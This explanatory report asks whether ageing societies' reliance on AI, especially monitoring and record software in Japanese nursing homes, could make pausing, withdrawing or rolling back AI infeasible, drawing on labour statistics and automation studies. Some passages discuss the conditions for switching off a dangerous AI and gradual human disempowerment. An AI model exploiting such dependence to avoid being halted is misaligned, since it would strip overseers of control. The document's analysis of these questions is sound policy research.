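# Can Demographic Dependence on AI Make Pausing or Rolling It Back Infeasible?

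## What it would mean to pause or roll back AI in an ageing society

In Japan, South Korea and much of Europe, the working-age population is shrinking while the number of very old people rises. Employers and governments there have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) and robots for work they cannot find people to do in care homes, freight and local offices. Meanwhile, researchers and politicians have argued about whether societies should be ready to halt AI if a serious safety problem appears. A halt can mean pausing the building or release of new systems, withdrawing a system already in use, or rolling back to an earlier version or an older way of working. A service has a demographic dependence on AI when it cannot meet demand without AI because too few workers are available to do the work instead. Such a service may have nobody to take over if its AI is halted.

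An imaginary care home has sixty residents and two workers on the night shift. Sensors in the beds register when a resident gets up, and software decides which alerts reach the workers' phones. The developer discovers that under some conditions the software drops alerts from residents who have fallen. If the home switched it off, the workers would have to go back to checking every room on foot. If each check took five minutes, one round would take the two of them two and a half hours, with no time left over for anyone who needed help. Four people worked the night shift before the sensors were installed, but two have since retired, and the manager has advertised their posts for a year without an applicant.

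Applied to a whole country, the worry becomes an argument in five steps:

1. **Scarcity.** The working-age population (people aged 15 to 64) shrinks while demand for care, transport and public services holds up or grows, so employers cannot fill their posts.
2. **Adoption.** Services turn to AI for the work they cannot staff.
3. **Lost fallback.** Over time these services lose their fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills, equipment and older systems that could take over if the AI stopped.
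4. **Immediate harm.** A halt then hurts people at once, because the work simply does not get done.
5. **Refusal.** Governments foresee that harm and will not order a halt, even when they have good reason to fear the AI.

Each step in the argument could fail on its own. Employers short of workers can raise pay, recruit abroad or cut the service instead of automating it. A service can adopt AI and still keep enough trained people to manage without it. A government might accept considerable harm from a pause if the danger of continuing to use AI looked worse. The steps also need different kinds of evidence, because the claim that workers will be scarce rests on population statistics, while the claim that a government would refuse to pause AI is a prediction about politics.

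### Five ways to halt AI

People who argue over "halting AI" often mean different actions by it, and the argument about demographic dependence applies much more strongly to some than to others. In the table, a frontier model means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

| Act | What stops | What keeps running | Steps that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the training of stronger models | Work on new frontier models | Every system already in use | Adoption |
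| Holding back a release | Outside access to a finished model | Every system already in use | Adoption |
| Withdrawing a model in use | One model, for all its customers | Other models and earlier versions | Lost fallback, immediate harm |
| Ending use in one sector | All AI in, say, care homes | AI everywhere else | Lost fallback, immediate harm |
| Switching off everything | All AI | Whatever people can run without it | Lost fallback, immediate harm |

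The last column omits scarcity because it applies to all five halts, none of which changes the number of workers. It also omits refusal because a government could refuse any of them, though for different reasons.

Pausing the training of new AI models would not immediately affect a care home, because its existing sensors would keep working. Any harm would come slowly, as more staff retired and the better software that the manager was counting on failed to arrive. A long pause could make that harm large, but the home would have time to recruit or reorganise. The same holds for a delayed release. Evidence that Japan's care homes cannot manage without their sensors therefore shows almost nothing about whether a laboratory can postpone its next training run. A government may still refuse to impose a pause because it fears slower growth or foreign competition, but those reasons have little to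 do with the care of current residents.

When a model is withdrawn, much depends on what can replace it. If only the newest version is faulty, a care home can go back to last year's. If every version has the fault, the home needs another supplier, and if every supplier has built on the same flawed model, it needs people to do the model's work.

Demography matters most when a whole sector stops using AI. A single care home that loses its software can borrow staff from a neighbouring home, but if all care homes lose theirs in the same week, they compete for the same few workers. Other industries might release some workers, since their own AI still runs. If all AI is switched off, they can't do this either, because every employer is short of staff at the same time.

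### Three meanings of "infeasible"

"Infeasible" can also mean three different things. A halt may be technically impossible because nobody has the means to carry it out. It may be too harmful to justify because stopping would do more damage than the fault that prompted it. Or it may be politically impossible because no government with the authority to order it will do so, or will keep to the order once people complain.

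Switching off the AI in the care home is technically trivial, but it may not be in larger systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists the assumptions behind the claim that a dangerous AI can simply be switched off: that people identify the danger in time, that it sits in components they can reach, and that interrupting it creates no greater hazard. Only the last of these concerns dependence. A shortage of workers does not stop anyone from switching the AI off, but it can make a rollback infeasible if nobody remembers how to run the service without it.

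Whether a halt is too harmful to justify depends on both the harm of stopping the AI and the harm of leaving it running. Dependence on AI affects only the first. Suppose a care home has two workers and uses software to detect falls at night. If the software misses one fall in ten thousand, turning it off would probably hurt more residents than it saved. If an outsider can use it to unlock the medicine cabinets, the home may do better to turn it off. A halt that begins in six months would also probably do less harm than one that begins tonight, because the home would have time to prepare.

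How much harm a halt to AI would do does not settle whether a government would order one. A government may refuse a halt that would do more good than harm, because families see at once what it does to their relatives, while nobody can identify the people it saved. Frightened ministers may also order a halt that does more harm than good. Showing that a halt would be harmful therefore does not show that no government would choose it, and the step from immediate harm to refusal in the numbered argument needs further support.

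### Collingridge's dilemma and lock-in

David Collingridge described a timing problem that predates modern AI, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, "change has become expensive, difficult, and time-consuming". That falls short of impossible, and Collingridge advised proceeding by trial and error, with flexible designs and decisions spread among many people, so that mistakes stay easy to correct.

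Ageing makes the dilemma worse in one respect. A technology usually becomes hard to remove because people build around it. In a country with a shrinking workforce, the old method is also gradually lost, even if nobody buys another sensor, because the people who practise it retire and fewer people replace them.

Economists and historians call it lock-in when past adoption makes leaving a technology much more costly than never having adopted it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, describe lock-in as a strong dependence on the path already taken, and one of their examples is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 and still the standard. They pair it with a stronger idea, practically irreversible change, which no group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time. Their example is electricity, because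 trying to eliminate it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life through the effects on health care and trade. Leaving QWERTY, by contrast, would make many people type badly for some weeks. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also count a change as irreversible if reversing it is either impossible or extremely costly, which combines two of the senses of "infeasible" that are separate in the care home example.

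Comparing a halt with never having adopted AI changes how one counts the harm. The two night workers would have retired anyway, and without sensors the home might have closed a floor years ago. Part of what a halt would expose is therefore a staff shortage that the software was covering, which no manager can prevent. The rest is lock-in: new staff never learned to do a night round, the owner took out the call bells, and the home admitted extra residents because the sensors allowed it. A manager can prevent much of this lock-in by keeping the bells and training the staff.

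### Who fears dependence, and who fears delay

Two groups of writers make versions of the argument, and they want opposite things.

Among those who worry about AI safety, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *Gradual Disempowerment*, their name for people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state without machines suddenly seizing power. They argue that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work to run. If AI replaces that work, the second safeguard weakens. For instance, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Pressure in one system then spreads to the others, as companies that gain from replacing workers use their money to shape policy.

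They describe one way the fallback is lost, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect machines to take over a task, firms stop training staff for it and young people stop learning it. The skill starts to disappear before the machine is ready, which makes the machine more necessary when it arrives.

The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe fits ageing societies only imperfectly. In it, machines outcompete workers who are still available, whereas the care home lacks workers in the first place. This makes a return to human labour harder than in their scenario, because there are no displaced night workers to rehire. It also leaves the remaining workers with more bargaining power than they would have in an economy that no longer needed them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios of this kind, objects that they take uninterrupted technological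 progress for granted. A halt would interrupt that progress, so anyone who uses the scenarios to show that halts are unlikely has to defend the assumption separately, possibly by appealing to demographic dependence.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a situation closer to that of a care home. An organisation may keep both the legal authority and the physical access it needs to stop a system, yet find stopping increasingly hard because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, since independent backup systems, staff who keep their expertise, and rehearsed changeover procedures all make stopping easier. They say the capacity to intervene depends on several factors, including authority, the ability to isolate a system, how far important functions rely on it, and whether an independent fallback exists. An ageing population mainly affects the last two. Like *Gradual Disempowerment*,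 their work is conceptual. It gives reasons to expect dependence to weaken control but does not measure how far that has happened anywhere.

The other group fears delay. In *AI Takes Our Jobs Away*, an opinion piece for the German technology outlet heise, Sändig argues that Germany should speed AI up because it is running short of workers. Citing the sociologist Aladin El-Mafaalani, Sändig estimates that 1.2 to 1.3 million Germans will retire each year over the next 15 to 20 years while only about 800,000 young people start work, a yearly gap of 400,000 to 500,000 that immigration is unlikely to close. On this view, a moratorium would resemble an exaggerated immune response that harms the body more than the disease does. Sändig treats two calls for restraint as modern Luddism. One is the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months,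 and the other is a demand by the service union ver.di that companies stop using generative AI until questions of copyright and personality rights are settled. The retirement figures bear much more directly on ver.di's demand, because it would have required German employers to switch off some of their software, whereas the letter would have left all of it running.

In the United States, the worry is public money. The Washington Examiner's *AI is our only hope to avoid austerity* (2026) starts from a national debt of $38 trillion and a shrinking labour force that must pay for the largest and wealthiest generation ever to retire. Official and academic sources are milder. The International Monetary Fund thinks AI could help make up for Asia's shrinking workforce, provided that adoption spreads evenly across the region, according to AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's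 ageing population problem* (2026). In *The Silver Linings Of an Aging World* (2026), the economist Acemoglu calls for investment in technology together with institutions adapted to longer lives.

These are arguments for adopting AI, or against slowing it. A country could accept them all and still keep the means to switch off a faulty system. But a government that has told voters that AI will pay for their pensions and staff their hospitals will find it awkward to order a halt.

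### How far ageing has gone

The usual measure of this pressure is the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 or over for every 100 people aged 15 to 64. A ratio of 50 means two people of working age per older person. The World Bank's *Age Dependency Ratio* (2026) puts Japan's ratio at 50.7 in 2024 and 51.0 in 2025. The World Bank's *Age Dependency Ratio* (2025) puts South Korea's at 27.5 in 2024, up from 9.9 in 2000. The 2024 figures allow a comparison of all five economies.

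| Economy | Old-age dependency ratio, 2024 | People aged 15–64 per older person | Source and last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 50.7 | 2.0 | World Bank, July 2026 |
| European Union | 34.6 | 2.9 | World Bank, December 2025 |
| United States | 27.7 | 3.6 | World Bank, July 2025 |
| South Korea | 27.5 | 3.6 | World Bank, July 2025 |
| China | 21.2 | 4.7 | World Bank, July 2025 |

Old-age dependency ratios differ a little across national and regional statistics. Eurostat's *Population structure and ageing* puts the European Union at 33.9 on January 1, 2024, and Financial News (2026), a South Korean outlet, gives 29.9 for South Korea in 2025. These gaps hardly matter compared with the differences in how these countries' ratios are projected to change.

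South Korea and the United States have similar old-age dependency ratios today, but *Old Age Dependency* (Fleck, 2026) reports United Nations projections that South Korea's will reach 75.6 by 2050 and the American ratio only 37.9. China's would rise to 52.3, slightly above Japan's current level. On these projections, the United States faces the mildest demographic pressure of the three, so the phrase "only hope" is hard to defend there on demographic grounds alone.

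The ratio is also a crude measure. Our World in Data's *Old-age dependency ratio* (2026) points out that it ignores who actually works, though many people under 65 have no job and many over 65 do. The ratio can also barely change while the need for care rises. In Japan, the number of people aged 65 or over fell by 23,000 in the year to October 2025, and the number aged 15 to 64 fell by 199,000, according to the Statistics Bureau's official population estimates, *人口推計* (2026). Over the same year, the number aged 75 or over, who are more likely to need care, grew by 496,000 to 21.3 million. Japan's government already projects a widening shortage of care workers.

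A high ratio also does not show that AI can fill the gap. Rees (2026), in *Old workers, young machines*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, finds that AI and robots replace people most readily in industries with young workforces, such as finance, and that industries with older workforces and many employees, such as agriculture and health, have less scope for automation. Sändig similarly concedes that an ageing society buys fewer cars and more care, and so moves from goods that machines make easily to services that have been difficult to scale. If care is hard to automate, a home that installs sensors still needs most of its staff, and halting AI would remove less of its capacity. But a home with two workers on at night has very little spare capacity, and even a small loss may use it up.

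## How a shrinking workforce leads to automation

Economists usually explain why labor shortages lead to automation through wages. When fewer people in a region are willing to pack boxes, warehouses raise pay to compete for those who remain. A packing machine that was too expensive last year may then cost less than the workers it would replace, so the warehouse buys it. Engineers and investors also focus on machines for the jobs that have become expensive. Once the machines improve, even employers who have no trouble hiring may buy them.

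Two things can interrupt this process. An employer who cannot raise prices may be unable to raise pay, and for some jobs nobody sells a suitable machine. Japanese care homes face both problems, because the government sets their fees and most hands-on care still requires a person.

### Ageing and industrial robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, turned this explanation into a mathematical model and tested it on factory robots. In their model, every industry combines production tasks, such as welding, with support tasks. Middle-aged workers do all the production tasks and older workers do all the support tasks. Real workers lose strength and dexterity gradually, but the simplification makes the effect of ageing easier to follow. Suppose a production worker earns a wage W and does as much work as A machines, and a machine rents for P. A firm then replaces the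 worker whenever

W / A > P,

provided that somebody has already invented a machine for the task. A worker who earns $30 an hour and does the work of two machines costs $15 for each machine's worth of work, so the firm automates if a machine rents for less than $15.

As a population ages, middle-aged workers become scarce relative to older ones and their wage rises, which makes machines cheaper than workers in more industries. The higher wage also makes inventing new machines more profitable, so machines become available for more tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo predict the strongest response in industries that rely heavily on middle-aged workers and whose tasks are easy to automate. In countries that develop machines because they are ageing, the wage of middle-aged workers stays higher than before even after the machines arrive. Wages can fall in countries that only import the machines.

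To test the model, they compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the change in the ratio of people aged 56 or over to people aged 21 to 55, from 1990 to its expected level in 2025. They included expected ageing because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm buying one has to look ahead. Countries where the ratio rose by ten percentage points more added 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of about 3 over the period. Ageing alone accounted for about 35 percent of the differences between countries in robot adoption. In the faster-ageing half of the countries, the number of robots per thousand workers rose from 0.87 to 5.05, compared with a rise from 0.40 to 1.90 in the slower-ageing half.

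Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether something other than ageing, such as better schools or fewer immigrants, might explain why ageing countries have more robots. They predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1985, and got a very similar result. They also found no effect of ageing on the adoption of computers or of machine tools that still need an operator. This suggests that firms were replacing workers, not just buying more equipment of every kind.

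The study is strong evidence about factories, but it focuses on industrial automation and does not test whether ageing has the same effect in services. Its main comparison also had to exclude Japan, because the organisation that counts the world's robots changed how it defined robots there in 2000.

### What firms report about AI

The robot data end in 2014, well before firms could buy today's AI. In *Aging Economies and AI Adoption*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Nguyen (2026) examined whether firms short of domestic labour adopt more labour-saving technology of any kind, including AI. In World Bank surveys between 2022 and 2025, 89,380 private firms in 144 countries were asked to describe in their own words any recent improvement to the way they work. Nguyen used the language model Claude to sort the answers. A Moldovan toymaker that had automated its assembly with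 AI counted as an adopter, as did a German firm that had automated welding with robots. A Peruvian firm that had opened an online shop did not, because the shop did not directly replace labour. Nguyen also sorted 50 answers by hand, and 90 percent of these classifications matched Claude's.

Only 1,656 firms, or 1.9 percent, counted as adopters, and just 221 of those mentioned AI explicitly. Nguyen compared firms of similar size and sector in countries with similar incomes and internet access. Where the old-age dependency ratio was ten points higher, firms were 0.6 percentage points more likely to be adopters, an increase of nearly a third on the average rate. (The paper's conclusion gives 0.15 points, which contradicts its main table.) The United Nations expects the world's ratio to rise by roughly ten points between 2025 and 2050. Firm size mattered more, with firms of 100 or more employees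 1.9 percentage points more likely to adopt than firms with fewer than 20.

Nguyen also examined whether wages rise with ageing, as the theory predicts. For each additional ten points in the dependency ratio, firms employed about 16 percent fewer people for the same sales and paid each of them about 41 percent more. The direction fits the theory, but a pay difference that large probably reflects more than ageing.

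The evidence is weakest for advanced economies and service firms, the groups most relevant to Japanese care. The surveys did not cover Japan. Nguyen found no significant effect among advanced economies alone, possibly because their populations are all old and differ too little in age to compare. There was also no significant effect among service firms when AI, robots and other automation were counted together. The effect disappeared when Nguyen weighted the answers to match each country's real mix of firms, which gives more influence to small firms in poor countries. For explicit AI alone, the link with ageing was positive but only borderline significant, which may be because there were only 221 adopters.

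These two studies are also difficult to use as evidence about *shrinking* workforces. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the balance between older and middle-aged adults, and showed that slower population growth did not explain their result. When Nguyen replaced the dependency ratio with the growth rate of the working-age population, the new measure had no significant link with adoption, and the estimated effect was in the opposite direction from the one expected. Nguyen concludes that firms respond more to ageing that has built up over decades than to recent changes in the number of workers. This distinction matters less for Japan, whose workforce is both old and shrinking, but a country whose workforce has only begun to shrink may automate less than is usually assumed.

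### Why services follow later

Factory work is easier to automate than care work because a factory makes the same part thousands of times, can arrange a room around a machine, and can keep people behind a fence. A care worker helping someone out of bed deals with a different body and a different room each time, and a mistake can break a hip. Small sites also make it harder to recover the price of a machine. In the minutes of a Japanese industry ministry panel on robot strategy, METI's *第２回 AI ロボティクス戦略検討会議 議事要旨* (2026), one member said that construction robots had to suit the size of the site and cost less than the labour they replaced. The same member asked for a new category of safety rules, between those for industrial robots and those for service robots.

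Services can adopt software more easily than robots. In Nguyen's data, service firms were more likely than manufacturers to report explicit AI, but manufacturers were well ahead when robots and other automation were also counted. AI will therefore probably help care homes with records and night-time monitoring long before it helps with bathing. Most Japanese nursing homes already use some equipment for records or monitoring.

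The Japanese government expects much the same order. *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, the Cabinet Secretariat's policy package for the government's robot strategy, sets a target of 10 million AI robots at work by 2040 in 18 sectors, including shipbuilding, farming, medicine, care and policing. Eight kinds of task come first, among them inspection, transport, cleaning and welding. In its roadmap, the Cabinet Secretariat leaves "finger work", which takes dexterity and judgment and would surely include dressing a resident, until about 2030 or later because of technical, cost and social hurdles.

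Japan's target of 10 million robots is a poor guide to how many workers it will lack. The strategy's first goal is industrial. The Cabinet Secretariat wants Japanese firms to win more than 30 percent of the world market, worth 20 trillion yen, by 2040. The number of robots was also added late. On April 30, 2026, METI's *AIロボティクス戦略とロードマップについて* (2026) listed 16 sectors but gave no number of robots among the main goals. The May 27 version added the 10 million figure, along with medicine and food as new sectors. About a month later, The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) linked the plan both to the shrinking population and to fears of relying on American and Chinese technology. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026) reported 387.3 billion yen of state aid for a domestic model to control robots, which the industry ministry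 hopes will help Japan catch up with the United States and China.

Ten million robots would not necessarily replace the 13 million people of working age that Japan expects to lose between 2020 and 2040, because a robot that moves boxes around a warehouse does not help a care home that lacks night staff.

### How many care workers Japan expects to need

Japan's health ministry gives a more direct estimate for care in *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026). Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in 2022, and the ministry estimates that it will need 2.40 million in 2026 and 2.72 million in 2040. The increase from 2022 to 2040 is 570,000, or about 32,000 workers a year. Over roughly the same period, the population aged 15 to 64 should fall from 75 million to 62 million. Japan had about 35 people of working age for each care worker at the start of the 2020s, and would have about 23 in 2040 if it met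 the ministry's estimate.

To produce the estimate, municipalities set out how much care they expect to provide, prefectures work out how many workers that would take, and the ministry adds up the results. The estimate therefore depends on how many older people will need care, how much care the insurance system will offer, and how many workers each service takes. If technology let each worker look after more residents, fewer workers would be needed.

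The 570,000 figure is the difference between a future need and a past headcount, although the ministry sometimes calls it a shortage. In 2015, the ministry had forecast a shortfall of 380,000 by 2025, a widely quoted figure based on comparing the need with projected supply.

| | 2015 forecast for 2025 | Current estimate for 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers needed | 2.53 million | 2.72 million |
| Workers to compare with | 2.15 million, the forecast supply for 2025 | 2.15 million, the actual number in 2022 |
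| Gap | 380,000 | 570,000 |

The workforce reached the supply forecast for 2025 three years early, in 2022, then fell slightly to about 2.13 million in 2023. The ministry now estimates that 2.40 million workers will be needed in 2026, well below the 2.53 million it once expected for 2025. If the workforce has stayed near its 2022 level, the shortage in 2026 is about 250,000, which is serious but a third smaller than the forecast shortage. The ministry has also lowered its estimate for 2040, which was 2.80 million in 2021.

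A forecast of how many care workers Japan will need is harder to check than a forecast of how many it will have, because a shortage may not appear only as unfilled posts. Care homes may also leave beds empty, staff may rush baths, and relatives may give up their jobs to provide care. The 570,000 figure could prove too high if municipalities plan for less care. It could also understate the shortage, because it assumes that Japan keeps the workers it had in 2022.

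The ministry also wants to cut working time in care by 20 percent by 2040 through more efficient work. If every employer managed that, the number of workers needed would fall from 2.72 million to about 2.18 million, almost exactly the workforce of 2022. In theory, this could close nearly the whole gap without adding staff. But if a country achieved it mainly through AI, halting AI could leave it short of up to about 540,000 care workers.

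### Other ways to fill the gap

Japan has alternatives to AI for addressing its shortage of care workers. The missing 570,000 workers amount to less than one percent of the 62 million working-age people Japan expects to have in 2040, so the country will have enough people to staff its care homes if it draws them away from other work. Several alternatives together could plausibly cover much of the gap, though no single one is likely to cover all of it.

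**Higher pay** is the most direct way to attract people. Because the state sets care fees, the money has to come from taxes, insurance premiums or the people receiving care. The health ministry raised fees to support increases in basic pay of 2.5 percent in 2024 and 2.0 percent in 2025. It then funded a further 10,000 yen a month for half a year, with 5,000 yen more for care staff whose employers were working on productivity, as part of a 192 billion yen package. Making the 10,000 yen permanent for 2.15 million workers would cost about 260 billion yen a year. The ministry described the package as an emergency measure to stop staff leaving, which suggests that pay has been lagging behind other industries.

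Better pay would also help keep staff, but retention has limited room to improve. According to the ministry, 15.7 percent of care workers leave their jobs each year, compared with an average of 15.0 percent across all industries. Reaching that average would prevent about 15,000 departures a year. Some of those workers would have moved to another care employer, so the gain for the sector would be smaller.

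AI might displace workers from other industries, and some could retrain for care. *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that many will. In its theoretical model, people who lose routine jobs either retrain or eventually leave the labour force, and older people retrain less often and give up sooner. The best speed of automation is therefore lower in an older country, even though its employers want more automation. This is a reason to slow automation that displaces older workers, such as 58-year-old clerks, but not automation that fills vacancies, such as a night shift nobody has applied for.

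Foreign workers already fill some care jobs in Japan. In 2024 the government set a ceiling of 135,000 care workers over five years for its main visa for the sector, and about 44,000 people held one at the end of that year. Even at the ceiling, they would fill less than a quarter of the 570,000 places. The visa lasts at most five years unless the worker qualifies for another status, such as by passing the national care examination, and Japan has to compete with other ageing countries for the same people. Still, immigration can reduce the pressure to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite research finding that American farms bought mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that suited them after the US government stopped admitting Mexican seasonal workers.

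Older people are the largest reserve of labour. Japan expects to have 39 million people aged 65 or over in 2040, so raising their employment rate by one percentage point would add about 390,000 workers across the economy. About a quarter of this age group already has a job, and the health ministry pays for introductory courses for middle-aged and older people new to care work. But lifting care home residents and working night shifts are among the hardest tasks to give a 70-year-old.

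Such recruits may be better suited to working as **care assistants**, who make beds, serve meals and clean so that trained staff have more time for residents. If assistants took over a tenth of the work, Japan would need about 270,000 fewer care workers in 2040. Employers would still have to find the assistants, and those who work mornings would not help cover nights. The ministry promotes the role, but its list of measures does not include a target number of assistants.

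**Family care** shifts the shortage to the jobs that family members leave. A country short of workers in every industry gains little when an experienced nurse or engineer stops work to care for a parent. Japan introduced long-term care insurance in 2000 partly to relieve families, yet about 106,000 people, most of them women, left a job to look after a relative in the year before the 2022 national employment survey.

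The remaining option is **reduced service**. The government can choose this openly, as it did in 2015, when it limited most new places in special nursing homes, the main public type, to people at the upper three of five levels of need. Service can also shrink without a decision. If the workforce stayed at 2.15 million and nothing else changed, care workers would be unable to provide about a fifth of the care planned for 2040. Families would provide some of it, and some older people would go without.

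## What care technology does in Japanese nursing homes

For more than a decade, Japan has subsidised machines that might let each care worker look after more residents, and most of its nursing homes now own some. But nearly all of these machines do only one part of a task, and a person still has to do the rest.

### The devices and what they do on a shift

The health ministry defines its categories of care technology in *介護現場の生産性向上等の推進* (2026). In autumn 2025 it asked care providers which devices they had bought, what they had paid and whether staff still used them. About a third of those asked replied (6,875 providers), and the ministry published their answers in *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026).

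| Device | What it does | Residential services that have it | Average price | Buyers that no longer use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record software | Stores and shares notes on each resident | 56.4% | 4.65 million yen for the whole system | 0.3% |
| Monitoring device | Alerts staff when a resident moves, gets up or may be unwell | 47.2% | 254,000 yen | 1.8% |
| Bathing aid | Helps a resident into and out of the bath | 26.2% | 3.32 million yen | 2.7% |
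| Intercom | Lets staff talk to each other across the building | 22.3% | not given | 4.7% |
| Lifting aid | Helps a worker move a resident between bed and wheelchair | 15.8% | 570,000 yen | 18.7% |
| Mobility aid | Steadies a resident who is walking or standing up | 4.4% | 518,000 yen | 11.8% |
| Communication robot | Talks or plays with residents | 2.9% | 394,000 yen | 18.8% |
| Toileting aid | Detects when a resident needs the toilet, or helps them there | 2.2% | 418,000 yen | 12.8% |

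The adoption column covers 2,565 residential services, from large nursing homes to small group homes for people with dementia. The last two columns cover every buyer in the survey, including some providers that care for people during the day or in their own homes.

Monitoring devices matter most at night, when they save workers from checking rooms where everyone is asleep. When a sensor under a mattress sends an alert, a worker still has to decide whether to go, walk to the room and take the resident to the toilet.

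When staff lift residents out of bed in the morning, they can wear a powered brace or use a separate machine that supports the resident. Either way, a worker has to fit the device, guide the resident and watch for signs of pain or fear. In the bathroom, a hoist can lower a resident into the water, but a worker still does the washing. Between these jobs, staff enter notes about meals, medicines and sleep on a tablet or phone, where the next shift reads them.

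### Which devices use AI

Japan's industry ministry defines a robot as a machine that senses, decides and acts (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026, *Robots and labor in the service sector*). Surveys use the term broadly, so a bed sensor that sends an alert counts as a monitoring robot.

Many of these decisions don't need AI. A sensor can send an alert whenever the weight on a mattress drops below a fixed level. AI becomes useful when the signal is harder to interpret. Financial News reported on a neck-worn sensor shown at a Tokyo trade fair in October 2026. It uses AI to pick out the sound of swallowing, so that a specialist can judge whether a resident's food needs changing. The same month, Panasonic began testing a system that uses AI and sensors to spot early signs that a resident's health is changing. The test is in a working care setting, according to クラウド Watch's *パナソニックHD、AIとセンサーで介護現場を支援する「予兆ソリューション」を開発*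 (2026).

None of the devices in the table needs a frontier model. Record software comes closest, because a general-purpose language model can transcribe speech and draft notes. One office that plans care for people living at home told the ministry that these AI tools had greatly cut the time it spent on records. If the developer withdrew its newest model, such an office could probably use an older one, and if that didn't work, staff could type the records themselves.

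A halt to frontier models would therefore leave almost all the equipment in a nursing home running. A fault in the monitoring product would be more serious for the home, which might have to switch off every sensor from that manufacturer.

### Why sensors spread and lifting aids did not

The Care Work Foundation, which surveys Japanese care employers every year, began asking about robots in 2016. That year, 17.6 percent of nursing homes had any kind of robot. In 2017, 26 percent of the 857 homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied had one. Monitoring devices were in 14.9 percent of those homes and lifting aids in 7.7 percent.

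Eight years later, the gap between the two had widened. In the foundation's October 2025 survey, 66.7 percent of residential facilities used bed sensors every day and only 9.1 percent used lifting aids, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026). Among care providers of all types, 1.0 percent used conversation robots daily.

The foundation's figure for sensors is well above the 47.2 percent in the health ministry's survey from the same autumn. The two surveys drew different samples, and the ministry's residential group includes many small services that have less use for sensors. In both surveys, far more providers used monitoring devices than lifting devices. The ministry's figure for monitoring was up from 30.0 percent in fiscal 2022. Its figure for record software rose even more, from 10.2 to 56.4 percent, though so large a jump in three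 years may partly reflect a change in what providers counted.

Subsidies should have produced the opposite result. Actu Alt Plus reports that public funds covered up to 300,000 yen for an ordinary device but up to 1 million yen for a lifting or bathing aid. The 1 million yen limit is well above the average price of a lifting aid.

Sensors are also not obviously cheaper than lifting aids. A home with sixty residents would pay about 15 million yen to put an average-priced monitoring device in every room, whereas several workers can share one lifting aid. But a home can start with sensors for the few residents most likely to fall, and many have not bought more. Only a third of the buyers in the ministry's survey had enough devices to monitor every resident.

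The ministry's figures suggest that time is a better explanation than price. Among buyers of lifting aids, 84 percent noticed less physical or mental strain on staff, slightly more than the 78 percent for monitoring devices. But only 39 percent found that lifting aids made work more efficient, compared with 67 percent for monitoring devices. A worker has to fetch the machine, fit it and put it away. If that added three minutes to each transfer, a home that made 100 transfers a day would lose five hours of work a day. Workers who skip the machine save time immediately, but the damage to their backs may take years to appear.

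Lack of interest among care workers seems an unlikely reason. When the ministry asked a small group of 126 providers what had prompted them to buy lifting or mobility aids, about half mentioned a proposal from their own care staff. Yet nearly one in five buyers of lifting aids no longer used them.

Bathing aids also handle the resident's body and cost almost six times as much as lifting aids, yet they are more common, and fewer than 3 percent of buyers have given them up. A likely reason is that residents come to the bath, so a home can design the room around the machine. Staff have to move a lifting aid from bed to bed, often in cramped rooms.

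The health ministry later concentrated support on monitoring devices, record software and intercoms in its supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, because it had confirmed that they reduce working hours. The state and prefectures pay four-fifths of the cost and the provider pays the rest.

### Do homes with robots employ fewer people?

Factories usually buy welding robots so that they need fewer welders. Eggleston and colleagues used the foundation's 2017 survey to test whether robots similarly reduced staffing in nursing homes.

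Simply comparing staffing in homes with and without robots would be misleading. The 223 homes with robots were larger, and more of them had a human resources manager, so they might have attracted staff even without robots. If homes bought robots because they could not recruit, the comparison could instead understate any benefit to staffing.

Eggleston and colleagues therefore used subsidies, which gave homes a reason to own robots that was unrelated to how well they were run. From 2015, Japan's central government gave prefectures money to improve care, and some spent part of it on robots. In 2017 the subsidies typically covered half the price, up to 100,000 yen per robot. Some prefectures planned to subsidise more than one robot per nursing home, and others planned none. For every ten extra robots that a prefecture planned to subsidise per hundred homes, the share of homes with a robot was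 about four percentage points higher. The researchers used the planned number as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the outcome only through the cause being studied, and estimated how much staffing differed because of the extra adoption.

On this estimate, adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28 percent, the number of nurses by 39 percent and total staff by about 26 percent. It also made managers 26 percentage points less likely to call staff retention a problem. Robots had no clear effect on the hiring of foreign workers. They also had no clear effect on revenue growth, possibly because the homes were already nearly full.

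All the extra staff were on flexible contracts, often part-time. The estimated effect on permanent employees was slightly negative and not statistically significant. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence of an increase in care, because a home that replaces one full-time worker with two who each work half the week has more employees but provides the same amount of care. The survey did not record hours, and Eggleston and colleagues accept that the effect in full-time equivalents may have been zero.

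The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. Eggleston and colleagues say that robots roughly doubled the number of care workers on flexible contracts, from an average of about 12. But they measured the effect on a logarithmic scale, where their figure of 1.06 means that the number nearly tripled. A few bed sensors and lifting aids seem unlikely to have had so large an effect. The simple comparison found only about 4 percent more care workers in total, which could be due to chance, and no real difference in retention.

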